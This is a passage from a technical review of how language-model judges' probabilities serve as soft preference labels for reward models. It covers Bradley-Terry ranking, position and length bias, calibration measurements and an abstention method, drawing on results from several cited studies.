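Their main dataset, SummEval, has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. People scored every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking and the human ranking, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The first two columns use a random 48 of the 240 possible comparisons for each article, and the last two use all 240.

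| Judge | Hard, 48 | Soft, 48 | Hard, 240 | Soft, 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 | 0.268 | 0.279 | 0.284 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.331 | 0.377 | 0.393 | 0.393 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.319 | 0.332 | 0.381 | 0.377 |
| Flan-T5 3B | 0.366 | 0.426 | 0.436 | 0.443 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.334 | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.405 |

The probabilities helped every judge with 48 comparisons but made almost no difference with all 240. When a summary has been compared with every other summary, its win count is fairly precise, so knowing how lopsided each win was adds little. When it has been compared with only a few, a narrow loss to a good summary should count differently from a lopsided loss to a poor one, and the probabilities carry some of that information. Most preference datasets for reward models compare each response only once or twice, so the 48-comparison result is more relevant to training.

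The experiment can't show whether log-odds are the right scale. Liusie and colleagues also fitted a version in which the quality gap rises linearly with the probability. With 48 comparisons, its correlations were within 0.004 of soft Bradley-Terry's for every judge. A Spearman correlation depends only on order, so two scales that space the responses very differently can produce the same correlation. The spacing matters for reinforcement learning, which receives it through the reward model.

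In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with eight newer open judges of up to about 9 billion parameters, and the probabilities did worse. With every pair compared, hard Bradley-Terry had a higher overall correlation than soft Bradley-Terry for six of the eight judges on SummEval and six of the eight on Topical-Chat, a dataset of 60 conversations with six candidate responses each. Many of the differences were tiny, but Mistral 7B's correlation on Topical-Chat was 0.484 with hard labels and 0.404 with soft ones.

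Qian and colleagues point out that if a judge's log-odds added up exactly, the ranking would be the same with or without rounding. Rounding can improve the ranking only if the sizes of the probabilities are inconsistent enough to distort it. Judges with more preference cycles tended to gain more from rounding, though Mistral 7B was an exception on the coherence of summaries.

Qian and colleagues also report that soft Bradley-Terry beats simply averaging each response's probabilities, for instance by 0.453 to 0.361 for Llama 3.1 8B on SummEval. Its global ranking structure, which they credit for the gain, can't be the reason, because when every pair has been compared equally often, the best-fitting soft Bradley-Terry scores always put the responses in the order of their average probabilities. Consistent with this, Liusie and colleagues report identical correlations for the two methods with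 all 240 comparisons. The gain probably arises because Qian and colleagues averaged the probabilities over the two presentation orders before fitting Bradley-Terry but not before taking the simple average. If so, it comes from reducing position bias.

### Different scales for different judges

Qian and colleagues' main contribution is a way to combine several judges into what they call a jury. In their model, each judge has its own scale c, and the judge's log-odds equal the quality gap divided by c. If the quality gap is 1.39, a judge with c = 1 gives a probability of 0.80, one with c = 0.5 gives 0.94, and one with c = 2 gives 0.67. A label of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a gap of 0.69 if it comes from the judge with c = 0.5, and 2.77 if it comes from the judge with c = 2. The method estimates the scales and the quality scores together, without human labels.

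With a single judge, changing c doesn't affect the ranking, because it scales all the scores equally. Only the ratio of one judge's c to another's is meaningful. A developer who trains on labels from one judge still has to choose an overall scale for the rewards, and one who mixes labels from several judges also has to account for these ratios.

The table gives Spearman correlations with human rankings for the jury of eight. In the third dataset, NovelEval, judges decide which passages are relevant to a question. Qian and colleagues used only 7 of its 21 questions because the judges' preferences on the other 14 were close to random.

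| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | NovelEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Bradley-Terry | 0.473 | 0.573 | 0.434 |
| Soft Bradley-Terry | 0.494 | 0.585 | 0.453 |
| Soft Bradley-Terry with a scale per judge | 0.505 | 0.599 | 0.469 |

With the eight judges combined, soft labels did better than hard ones, although they usually did worse for individual judges. Averaging over the judges probably cancels some of their inconsistencies. Adding the scales improved the correlations by another 0.01 to 0.02. The significance tests compared the new method with simple averaging, not with ordinary soft Bradley-Terry, so it is unclear how reliable this last gain is.

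The multiplier c absorbs a judge's mistakes, so it is not purely a unit conversion. Suppose a judge gives 0.99 to the better response in 80% of pairs and 0.01 in the rest. It gives the better response 0.79 on average, so it gets about the same scale as a judge that gives 0.79 every time. Multiplying log-odds by c would give sensible gaps for the second judge but very inaccurate ones for the first.

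The fitted scales are consistent with this. Across the eight judges, 1/c correlated at 0.90 with freedom from cycles on SummEval and at 0.93 on Topical-Chat. It correlated less strongly with how well each judge's own ranking matched the human one, at 0.72 and 0.67. Position bias may explain some of the apparent cycles. The average cycle rate for engagingness on Topical-Chat was 0.44, but with six responses and one winner per pair, at most 8 of the 20 triples can form a cycle, a rate of 0.40. Qian and colleagues may therefore have counted cycles before averaging the two presentation orders.

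Better rankings don't confirm the unit conversion either. When every judge has compared every pair, the model ranks responses by a weighted average of the judges' probabilities, with weights proportional to 1/c. The improvement shows that giving inconsistent judges less weight helps, which would be true however the probabilities are interpreted.

Giving each judge a separate scale for each kind of quality, such as coherence or fluency, improved the overall correlations only marginally. This gives the strength reading mild support, because it suggests that a judge's scale is fairly stable from one criterion to another. But the model still uses a single scale for all pairs within a criterion, so it can't be used to detect cases like the typo, where a small difference is obvious.

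### Findings that separate strength from credence

Several of these results are consistent with the probabilities measuring either strength of preference or the judge's certainty about the winner. Accuracy would rise with the quality gap in both cases. Soft labels would also help in both cases when comparisons are scarce, because a ranking should give more weight to a comparison if the difference is large or if the judge is sure of the winner. The success of hard labels with individual judges is some evidence against both readings, because it suggests that the sizes of the probabilities contain a lot of error, whatever they measure.

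Additivity better separates the strength reading from the credence reading, because a judge with coherent beliefs can fail the test. Suppose the judge is 70% sure that A is better than B and 80% sure that B is better than C. The chance that both are true, which would make A better than C, is at least 50%. Any credence from 50% to 100% that A is better than C is coherent, but the exact strength reading requires 90%. The failures that Xu and colleagues measured are therefore evidence against exact strength but not against credence. They aren't evidence against the vote-share reading either, because the same limits apply to vote shares in a group whose members each have a consistent ranking.

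A judge's preferences can form a cycle even when its probabilities are coherent credences. Any ranking without ties makes one or two of the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" true, so coherent credences in the three must sum to between 1 and 2. A judge that gives each statement 0.6 has a cycle, but its credences are coherent because they sum to 1.8. If it gives each 0.9, the sum is 2.7, so they can't be coherent credences about a fixed ranking. The strength reading rules out both cases, because it requires the log-odds around a loop to sum to zero. Counting cycles doesn't distinguish the two cases, but summing the three probabilities would, and it needs no human labels.

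The judge-specific scales are weak evidence that the probabilities track credence rather than strength of preference. Judges that ranked texts better on their own tended to have smaller scales, meaning that their probabilities favoured the better response more strongly. Credence would explain this pattern, since better information should make a judge more certain, whereas it should make estimates of quality gaps more accurate, not larger. The evidence is weak because random errors in strength labels would also give the worse judges larger scales.

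There is also some direct evidence that a judge can be uncertain between responses that are not close in quality. In an experiment with 500 prompts, Landesberg had a judge write a score and a 95% confidence interval for each of four responses. Wider intervals correlated only weakly with choosing the wrong response (0.08), but more strongly with how much quality was lost when the choice was wrong (0.34). The judge's uncertainty therefore went with larger differences between responses, whereas under the strength reading it would indicate that the responses were nearly equal. These were written intervals around individual scores, and token probabilities from pairwise comparisons may behave differently. If they behave the same way, soft labels would set the smallest reward gaps on some of the pairs where choosing correctly matters most.

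## Position bias and other artifacts in the number

A judge's log-odds can also include terms unrelated to the content of the responses. The best-studied is position bias, which is also the easiest to isolate because a developer can swap the two responses and query the judge again.

### A model of position bias

Let d be the log-odds that the judge would give response A if position had no effect, and let b be the amount that coming first adds. The judge's log-odds for A are then d + b when A comes first and d - b when A comes second. If b is negative, the judge favours whichever response comes second. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to language-model judges and traces it to a 1977 extension of Bradley-Terry by Davidson and Beaver.

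Suppose the judge's log-odds for A would be d = 1 without position bias, and the bias adds b = 2 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. The log-odds for A are then 3 when it comes first and -1 when it comes second, which correspond to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.27. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.61. Averaging the log-odds instead cancels b and leaves 1, which corresponds to the unbiased probability of 0.73.

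Averaging the probabilities therefore stops the label from favouring a position but leaves it too close to 0.5. The target reward gap is 0.45 instead of 1. The log-odds of the averaged probability are

log[(exp(d) + c) / (exp(-d) + c)], where c = (exp(b) + exp(-b)) / 2

The table shows the result for b = 2.

| Preference d | Probability without bias | Averaged probability | Target gap from the averaged probability |
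|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 2.74 |

Averaging the probabilities over both orders shrinks small preferences to about 42% of their size and reduces large ones by about 1.3 in log-odds. The gaps also no longer add up. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, the averaged labels put A above B by 0.45, B above C by 0.45, and A above C by 1.05 rather than 0.90. Cai and colleagues make the general point that when b isn't zero, order-averaged probabilities usually don't fit any set of Bradley-Terry scores, even if the judge's underlying preferences fit one perfectly. A fair repeat of Xu and colleagues' additivity test would average the log-odds instead of the probabilities.

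The shrinkage may also partly explain why Zhai and colleagues, who averaged probabilities over both orders, got better results after stretching the labels towards 1.

Neither kind of average records how much the two orders disagreed, so a label of 0.5 can mean indifference or, if it comes from 0.99 and 0.01, position bias. A strong bias can even hide a real preference. With a preference of d = 2 and a bias of b = 6 in log-odds, the judge gives 0.9997 and 0.018, which average to 0.51, whereas averaging the log-odds recovers 0.88. A developer who stores both probabilities can tell these cases apart without running the judge again.

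### When the model fails

Averaging the log-odds cancels b as long as coming first helps A as much as it helps B within each pair, even if b varies between pairs. If coming first adds 2 for A but only 1 for B, the log-odds are d + 2 and d - 1, and their average is d + 0.5. This could happen if the first response affects how the judge reads the second, and a confident response gains more from going first than a cautious one. The two probabilities aren't enough to detect the error, because a different d with a symmetric b fits them equally well.

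Averaging log-odds also gives a lot of weight to extreme probabilities. If the judge gives A 0.99 in one order and 0.0001 in the other, the average probability is 0.495, but averaging the log-odds gives 0.09. The 0.09 is right if the 0.0001 reflects a strong preference for B. If the judge reasoned before answering, the difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 mostly reflects how firmly the last token follows from the reasoning, and the 0.09 is spurious. For such judges, averaging the probabilities is safer.

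### Flips, shifts and overall tilt

Researchers use "position bias" for several quantities. In *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, Wei, He and colleagues (2024) note that some papers count how often the verdict changes after the responses swap positions, while others measure how far the selection probabilities move. Which judge appears more biased can depend on which of these measures is used.

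| d | b | Probability when A is first | Probability when A is second | Verdict flips | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.27 | yes | 0.68 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.73 | no | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.48 | yes | 0.10 |

A verdict flips whenever b is larger than d in absolute value. The flip rate therefore counts trivial biases on close pairs and misses large biases on lopsided pairs. For soft labels, the shift is more informative, since a pair can keep the same winner in both orders and still get a badly distorted label.

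A third measure is the overall tilt, which is how far the first position's win rate is from 50%. Flips towards the first position cancel flips towards the second, so a judge can have no tilt and still flip often. Without ties, the flip rate is at least twice the tilt.

Wei and colleagues define position bias as the judge's accuracy when the response people preferred comes first minus its accuracy when that response comes second. They also correct for sampling noise. If sampling reverses a verdict with probability q, an observed accuracy of a corresponds to an underlying accuracy of (a - q) / (1 - 2q). With q = 0.1, observed accuracies of 0.80 and 0.60 become 0.875 and 0.625, and the bias rises from 0.20 to 0.25. Reading the token probabilities directly avoids this noise if the judge answers immediately.

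The choice of measure also affects whether reasoning seems to help. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares the judgements from the two orders by mean absolute error and mean squared error. In pairwise comparisons, removing the chain of thought always reduced the squared error, even where it increased the absolute error. Squared error gives more weight to large shifts, so a judge that moves by 0.15 on all ten pairs has a larger absolute error than one that moves by 0.98 on a single pair (0.15 against 0.10) but a much smaller squared error (0.02 against 0.10). Reasoning seems to produce more of these large shifts, as one would expect if it pushes the final probabilities to 0 or 1.

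### Measurements

Position bias was worse in the smaller judges that Lee and colleagues tested on summaries. The large PaLM 2 chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, compared with 21% for the small version and 56% for the extra-small one. A judge choosing at random each time would do so for 50% of pairs on average. The favored position also changed with size. When the large model chose the same position twice, it was the first one 94% of the time, whereas the small and extra-small models chose the second in 91% and 99% of such cases.

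The extra-small model was still a usable judge. A reward model trained on its labels agreed with people on 66.4% of held-out pairs, compared with 74.2% for the large judge's labels, and the language model trained this way clearly beat the baseline. Order averaging probably explains much of this. If the judge gives nearly opposite probabilities in the two orders, the label is close to 0.5 and has little effect on training, so most of the signal comes from the other 44% of pairs.

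In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a software development benchmark. On MT-Bench, the share of pairs for which a judge picked the same winner in both orders ranged from 57% (Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro) to 82% (GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku did so for only 23%. The more capable judges nearly always repeated their verdict when given an identical prompt, so random sampling doesn't explain why verdicts changed with the order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no position bias on MT-Bench but clearly favoured the second response on DevBench.

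Shi and colleagues also found that judges became more consistent as the quality gap grew, though with many exceptions. A constant b would produce this trend, because a larger d is harder to overturn, and the exceptions suggest that b varies from pair to pair. But Shi and colleagues measure the quality gap by win rate and count a flipped verdict as half a win for each side. If half of the verdicts flip, the win rate must be between 25% and 75%, so part of the relationship comes from how the gap is measured.

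More recent judges vary widely in position bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured the overall tilt of 21 judges on MT-Bench. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004 and GPT-5.4 at 0.083. Without ties, a tilt of 0.083 would mean that at least 17% of GPT-5.4's verdicts flipped when the order was swapped. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125) were also among the most repeatable judges, so asking the same question again in the same order doesn't reveal the bias.

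A judge with little position bias on one dataset may have a strong bias on another. Norman and colleagues found a modest tilt of 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5. *BayesJudge* (2026), which estimates a position parameter for each judge on the SummEval summaries, gives it -2.35, a strong preference for the second summary. If that number is on the same scale as b, the judge would give the first of two equally good summaries a probability of 0.09. The estimate is -0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and only -0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The position GPT-4o-mini favours also differs between papers. In *BayesJudge*, 273 of its 329 order-dependent cases favour the second summary, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it chose the first response in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions.

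*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It found no position bias in any of the 2026 language-model judges it tested, but did find it in every typed decision model, a kind of judge that returns a probability with its verdict. The language models answered in text, as in Norman and colleagues' study, which may matter for soft labels because those come from output probabilities.

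### Judges that wouldn't have answered with a letter

In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested what a label contains when the judge would have begun its answer with something other than a verdict. They had five open models of up to 8 billion parameters compare responses in both orders, using a prompt that asked for exactly one character. For each comparison, they recorded the more probable of the two verdict tokens. Separately, they let the model write up to 500 tokens (1,500 on a retry) and extracted its conclusion.

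The three Qwen3 judges often ignored the instruction on JudgeBench, a benchmark of technical questions. The 8B model would have started with a verdict token in both orders on only 51% of pairs. Among the 924 pairs where a Qwen3 judge would have started with something else in at least one order, the token reading flipped on 89.7%, compared with 47.5% for the written conclusions. In 827 of the 829 flips, the token reading favored the first position in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini nearly always started with a verdict, so they provide no independent test of the effect.

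On these pairs, b is large relative to d, so a label from a single order would mostly record which response came first. An order average close to 0.5 may be a reasonable label, because the judges were near chance on these pairs even after writing out an answer. The position bias hardly shows in accuracy, which differed by less than a point between the two readings in seven of the ten combinations of judge, benchmark and verdict tokens.

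Villuri and colleagues suggest generating text only where the judge wouldn't start with a verdict, which would have avoided 85.5% of the generation in their tests. That works for measuring flips, but soft labels need a number for every pair. A verdict reached after 500 tokens is either a hard label or has a probability near 0 or 1. Mixing such verdicts with probabilities read at the start of the answer would therefore give the largest target gaps to pairs where the judge didn't start with a verdict. A prompt that reliably produces a letter would be better. Villuri and colleagues also mention starting the judge's answer for it, though they haven't tested this.

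### Averaging, filtering and correcting

The table compares the remedies for a judge with b = 2.

| Method | Label when d = 1 | Label when d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in one order | 0.95 or 0.27 | 0.99 or 0.73 |
| Average the probabilities | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Average the log-odds | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Keep the pair only if both orders agree, with a hard label | none | 1 |
| Ask in one order and remove an estimated b of 2 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

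Averaging the probabilities from both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, removes noise from each label but leaves the same shrinkage towards 0.5 as asking once in a random order. As with sampled votes, the expected gradient is the same either way. The single-order labels in Constitutional AI would therefore have pulled the reward model towards the same compressed gaps, provided that neither response was more likely to come first.

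Averaging may also improve accuracy very little. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, it changed the accuracy of the typed decision models by between -0.2 and +3.8 points on 439 pairs, and only the largest gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. A developer who measures only agreement with people could conclude that the order hardly matters, even when the order changes the size of most labels.

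Agreement filtering discards the pairs on which the two orders disagree. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Dongwu Qian (2026) used it to train a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write less formulaic Chinese. Two instances of the judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared each pair, one in each order. They agreed on 307 of 382 pairs, which supplied hard labels for DPO. After training on 89 of these pairs, the model won 18 of 24 held-out comparisons with its earlier version, lost 2 and tied 4, according to the same judge.

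Filtering changes which preferences the reward model or language model is trained on. Under the constant-b model, a pair survives only if d is larger than b in absolute value. With b = 2, an unbiased judge would have given the winner a probability above 0.88, and with b = 0.5, above 0.62. A more biased judge therefore yields a smaller and more clear-cut dataset. If the surviving pairs get hard labels, no grading remains. A developer could keep their averaged log-odds instead, but would still lose the close pairs.

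Explicit correction estimates the position bias b and subtracts it. Cai and colleagues fit a score for every item and a position effect for every judge from counts of verdicts. They prove that this doesn't require showing any pair in both orders. Suppose the judge compares X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, and sees them in that order each time. The three log-odds sum to 3b, because the preferences cancel around the loop. A set of comparisons without any loop can't separate b from the preferences.

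They tested the method with verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks. When only 5% of the comparisons were in the swapped order, a ranking that ignored position predicted human preferences much worse, while theirs stayed stable. Each ranking covered 5 to 20 chatbots that the judges had compared many times. Most training data has only one or two comparisons per response, so individual scores would be hard to estimate.

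Token probabilities allow a simpler version. A developer could judge a sample of pairs in both orders, estimate the bias b as half the average difference in log-odds, and apply that correction to the remaining pairs, judged once. This nearly halves the number of queries and preserves the grading, but it depends on b being the same for every pair. If b is 3 for some pair and the developer removes 2, a preference of 1 for A becomes 2 when A comes first and 0 when it comes second. Because the bias varies so much between tasks, a developer would need at least a separate estimate for each kind of prompt.

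### Artifacts that survive a swap

Averaging over both orders cancels only the terms that change sign when the responses switch positions. Any term that follows a response to either position adds to d and remains in the average.

| Source of the artifact | Does swapping remove it? |
|---|---|
| Position | yes, if it is equally strong in both orders |
| Letter or number that marks a position | yes, together with position |
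| Letter or number that moves with its response | no |
| Probability on tokens other than the verdicts | only the resulting lean towards a position |
| Wording of the prompt | no |
| Length | no |
| The judge's liking for its own text | no |

A judge may favour the token "A" over "B" regardless of which responses they label. If "A" always marks the first response, this preference is part of b and cancels with it. But if a program keeps "A" on the same response when it swaps the order, the preference remains in both readings. The choice of labels can matter a great deal. For Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench, Villuri and colleagues found that the token reading flipped on 73% of pairs with the labels X and Y, 85% with A and B, and 91% with 1 and 2.

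The wording of the prompt is the same in both orders, so using both orders doesn't remove its effect either. Wei and colleagues found that the template significantly affected judges' performance, and they treat each combination of model and template as a separate judge. Wording can also determine whether the judge answers with a letter. In tests by Villuri and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B started with a verdict token in both orders on 99.8% of JudgeBench pairs. They cite an earlier study in which the same model began with a valid answer only 9.5% of the time under a multiple-choice prompt. Averaging over several wordings would reduce the effect of any one of them, but it would require more queries.

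Length bias is harder to deal with than position bias, because swapping the order of two responses doesn't change their lengths, and the longer one sometimes deserves to win. In Qian's filtered data, the shorter response won in 68% of pairs. After training on 240 of these pairs, the model's median output fell from 237 characters to 75, although the prompts asked for about 300. Balancing length across the dataset didn't help, and even training on pairs whose responses differed by at most 30 characters made the outputs shorter. An extra loss term that rewarded the model for reproducing the winning responses partly restored the length. Some of the preference for shorter responses may have been justified, since the original model often repeated itself, but the training result was bad either way. Checking for agreement between orders could not have prevented it.

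Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, about 0.01 or less for all 21 judges. But this measure doesn't control for quality. If longer responses tend to be better, a judge biased toward short ones could also show almost no correlation. So could a judge that favors long responses on some questions and short ones on others. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* still reports a verbosity bias in 2026 language-model judges, larger than in its typed decision models.

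Swapping doesn't remove a judge's preference for its own text either. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) called this self-enhancement bias but couldn't establish whether it existed. Judges sometimes favoured their own responses, but the differences were small, and a controlled test would require rewriting a response in another model's style without changing its quality, which is difficult. In the usual RLAIF setup, one model writes both responses, so a fixed bonus for the judge's own text would apply to both or neither. The risk is greater in datasets that mix the judge's responses with those from other sources. Furuta and colleagues had PaLM 2-L compare its own responses with ones from existing data, so any bonus for its own writing would have shifted all those labels toward its own responses.

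## How well calibrated judge probabilities are

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, response A should be better in 80% of the cases where the judge gives it a probability of 0.8. Researchers have used several standards for "better": the correct answer to a question that has one, one person's label, the majority label of several people, or the share of people who prefer A. A judge can be calibrated by one of these standards but not by another.

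### Calibrated to what?

Suppose a judge gives response A a probability of 0.8 over response B in each of 100 pairs, and ten people label every pair. In one possible dataset, eight of the ten people prefer A on every pair. In another, all ten prefer A on 80 pairs and B on the other 20.

| Test | Eight of ten prefer A on every pair | Unanimous for A on 80 pairs, for B on 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One random person's label | A wins 80%: calibrated | A wins 80%: calibrated |
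| Majority label | A wins 100%: 0.20 too low | A wins 80%: calibrated |
| Vote share of each pair | average error 0 | average error 0.32 |

The judge's probabilities match the vote shares exactly in the first dataset but are wrong for every pair in the second. A benchmark needs several labels per pair to show this difference. With only one, the two datasets look the same, because A wins 80% of the time in both.

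A judge's probability can match the share of readers who prefer a response without matching the chance that the response is correct. For example, if 80% of readers prefer response A because they miss an error in it, 0.8 is the right estimate of A's vote share even though A is incorrect.

Disagreement among people also limits how confident a judge should be. Lee and colleagues estimated that annotators agree on 73-77% of summary pairs. If two random people agree on 75% of pairs, and all pairs are equally divisive, the more popular response in each pair has about 85% support (0.85² + 0.15² is roughly 0.75). A judge that always picked the popular response would then match a random person's label about 85% of the time, so if it gave that response a probability of 0.97 every time, it would be overconfident by about 0.12.

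Many tests also leave out ties. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts differences between a judge's scores into probabilities, using a curve fitted to human choices. The probabilities are approximately calibrated for most of the judges and datasets tested, but the test covers only comparisons in which both the person and the judge picked a winner. The method then applies the same curve to near-ties, where the test provides little evidence of calibration.

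### Calibration before and after post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested pretrained models on multiple-choice questions and compared the probability the models gave each answer letter with how often that letter was correct. The larger models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options by letter, but calibration got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

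Later that year, Bai and colleagues plotted the calibration of a 52-billion-parameter judge and described its labels as fairly well calibrated. Each test comparison had a designated better response, so they were measuring the judge against something close to a correct answer. The pairs it labelled for training had no designated better response, so good calibration on the test comparisons is only indirect evidence about the training labels.

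OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of exam-style questions, GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. Calibration would be expected to worsen if reinforcement learning rewards a model for giving the right answer and not for giving accurate probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues had already found a similar problem in a model trained with human feedback, and changing the temperature largely fixed it.

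Later studies have found much larger errors in post-trained judges, but they don't show how much of the error comes from post-training, because they usually lack a pretrained version of the same judge and test judges on human preferences instead of exam answers. Preferences are harder to predict because people disagree, so a judge that stays as confident as it was on exams will have a higher ECE. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* calls overconfidence pervasive among current judges. It also criticises ECE for overlooking the confidence levels that matter most in practice, and proposes a measure that weighs accuracy at those levels against the number of cases in them.

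### Token probabilities against human preferences

Badshah and colleagues measured calibration on 2,000 human-labelled pairs from each of MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, after removing ties. The judges had to answer immediately. Confidence is the probability of the response the judge favoured.

Each cell in the table gives the ECE for a single order of the responses, then the ECE after averaging the probabilities over both orders.

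| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.239, 0.143 | 0.210, 0.104 | 0.218, 0.138 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.234, 0.174 | 0.140, 0.103 | 0.207, 0.169 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.198, 0.172 | 0.107, 0.071 | 0.201, 0.151 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.185, 0.145 | 0.092, 0.062 | 0.138, 0.112 |

With a single order, Qwen2.5 7B agreed with people on 73.1% of the MT-Bench pairs. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or 0.970. The same calculation gives 0.967 on RewardBench and 0.969 on Chatbot Arena. For the 32B model, it gives 0.981 on MT-Bench, 0.988 on RewardBench and 0.982 on Chatbot Arena, although the model agreed with people on 78% of MT-Bench pairs and 88% of RewardBench pairs. These judges seem to be about equally confident on easy and hard benchmarks. If so, much of the lower ECE on RewardBench comes from more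 verdicts being correct, rather than from the judges being better at identifying doubtful ones.

Results on the harder JudgeBench fit this pattern. Qwen2.5 7B judged only 59.6% of the pairs correctly and had an ECE of 0.335, so its average confidence could have been as high as 0.93.

If a judge's average confidence is 0.97 but its accuracy is 73.1%, training on its probabilities as labels makes the target reward gap too large. A label of 0.97 has a target gap of 3.5, while a label matching the judge's accuracy would have a gap of 1.0.

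Simple thresholds fail for the same reason. When Badshah and colleagues accepted only verdicts with a confidence of about 0.9 or more, they kept 90.7% of Qwen2.5 7B's verdicts on MT-Bench, and 25.1% of those were wrong. A calibrated judge would have been wrong on at most 10% of the verdicts kept. For Llama 3.1 70B, the threshold kept 80.9% of verdicts, and 18.4% of those were wrong.

Order averaging lowered the ECE in all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark. For Qwen2.5 7B on MT-Bench, accuracy rose by less than a point, to 73.8%, so nearly all of the drop in ECE came from less extreme probabilities. After averaging, this judge had the lowest ECE of the four judges on MT-Bench despite being the least accurate.

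Position bias is the likely reason, because it pulls the averaged probability towards 0.5 and so partly offsets the judge's overconfidence. The larger judges probably have less position bias, so averaging reduces their overconfidence less. The two errors need not cancel for any particular pair. Averaging the log-odds avoids this shrinkage, so it could well produce a worse ECE from the same judge.

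Averaging shrank the numbers, but it also helped separate right verdicts from wrong ones. On MT-Bench, the AUROC rose from 0.658 to 0.685 for the 7B model and from 0.704 to 0.777 for the 14B model. Disagreement between the two orders is a sign that a verdict is unreliable, and the average reflects that disagreement.

### An abstention rule

An uncalibrated probability can still be useful if more confident verdicts are right more often. Badshah and colleagues use the order-averaged probability this way. Their method, SCOPE, accepts a verdict only if the average is far enough from 0.5, and abstains otherwise.

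The user chooses a maximum error rate, such as 10%, and SCOPE needs a sample of human-labelled pairs to set the cutoff. With a 10% limit, each accepted wrong verdict in the sample adds 0.9 to a total, and each accepted right verdict subtracts 0.1. SCOPE picks the most permissive cutoff that leaves the total at -1 or below. With 100 accepted verdicts, this allows nine errors, because 9 × 0.9 - 91 × 0.1 = -1. The margin of 1 allows for a new pair that the judge gets wrong. Badshah and colleagues prove that the error rate among accepted verdicts then stays within the limit on average, as long as new pairs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

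With the error rate limited to 10%, SCOPE accepted 24.6% of Qwen2.5 7B's verdicts on MT-Bench, with an error rate of 9.7%, and 54.3% of Llama 3.1 70B's, with an error rate of 9.8%. On RewardBench, it accepted 59.4% of Qwen's verdicts and 93.5% of Llama's. Fifty labelled pairs were enough to keep the error rate below the limit, and with 200 pairs the number of accepted verdicts was close to its maximum in most cases.

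The cutoffs don't transfer well between benchmarks. A cutoff chosen for Qwen2.5 32B on RewardBench gave an error rate of 9.8% there, but 19.3% on MT-Bench and 20.3% on Chatbot Arena. A judge probability of 0.9 can therefore correspond to different error rates on different data, even with the same model and prompt.

Noisy labels make the method abstain more often. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the human labels used to set the cutoff, the share of Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts accepted on MT-Bench fell from 54.8% to 14.7%. The method can't distinguish a judge's mistake from a labeller's, so either one leads to more abstentions. Wrong labels also distort ECE, making a good judge look overconfident.

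### Token probabilities against a model's scores

Landesberg found even worse calibration in a smaller test on 490 pairs. In one prompt, Landesberg asked the judge for just "A" or "B" and read the token probabilities. In another, Landesberg asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that response A was better.

| Range | Average token probability for A | A won | Average stated probability for A | A won |
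|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-0.2 | 0.03 | 31% | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.2-0.4 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.29 | 41% |
| 0.4-0.6 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.43 | 53% |
| 0.6-0.8 | 0.69 | 36% | 0.69 | 46% |
| 0.8-1 | 0.98 | 61% | 0.88 | 76% |

Where the judge's token probabilities for A averaged 0.98, A won only 61% of the time. Training on a label of 0.98 pushes the reward gap toward 3.9, but the observed frequency would justify a gap of only 0.45.

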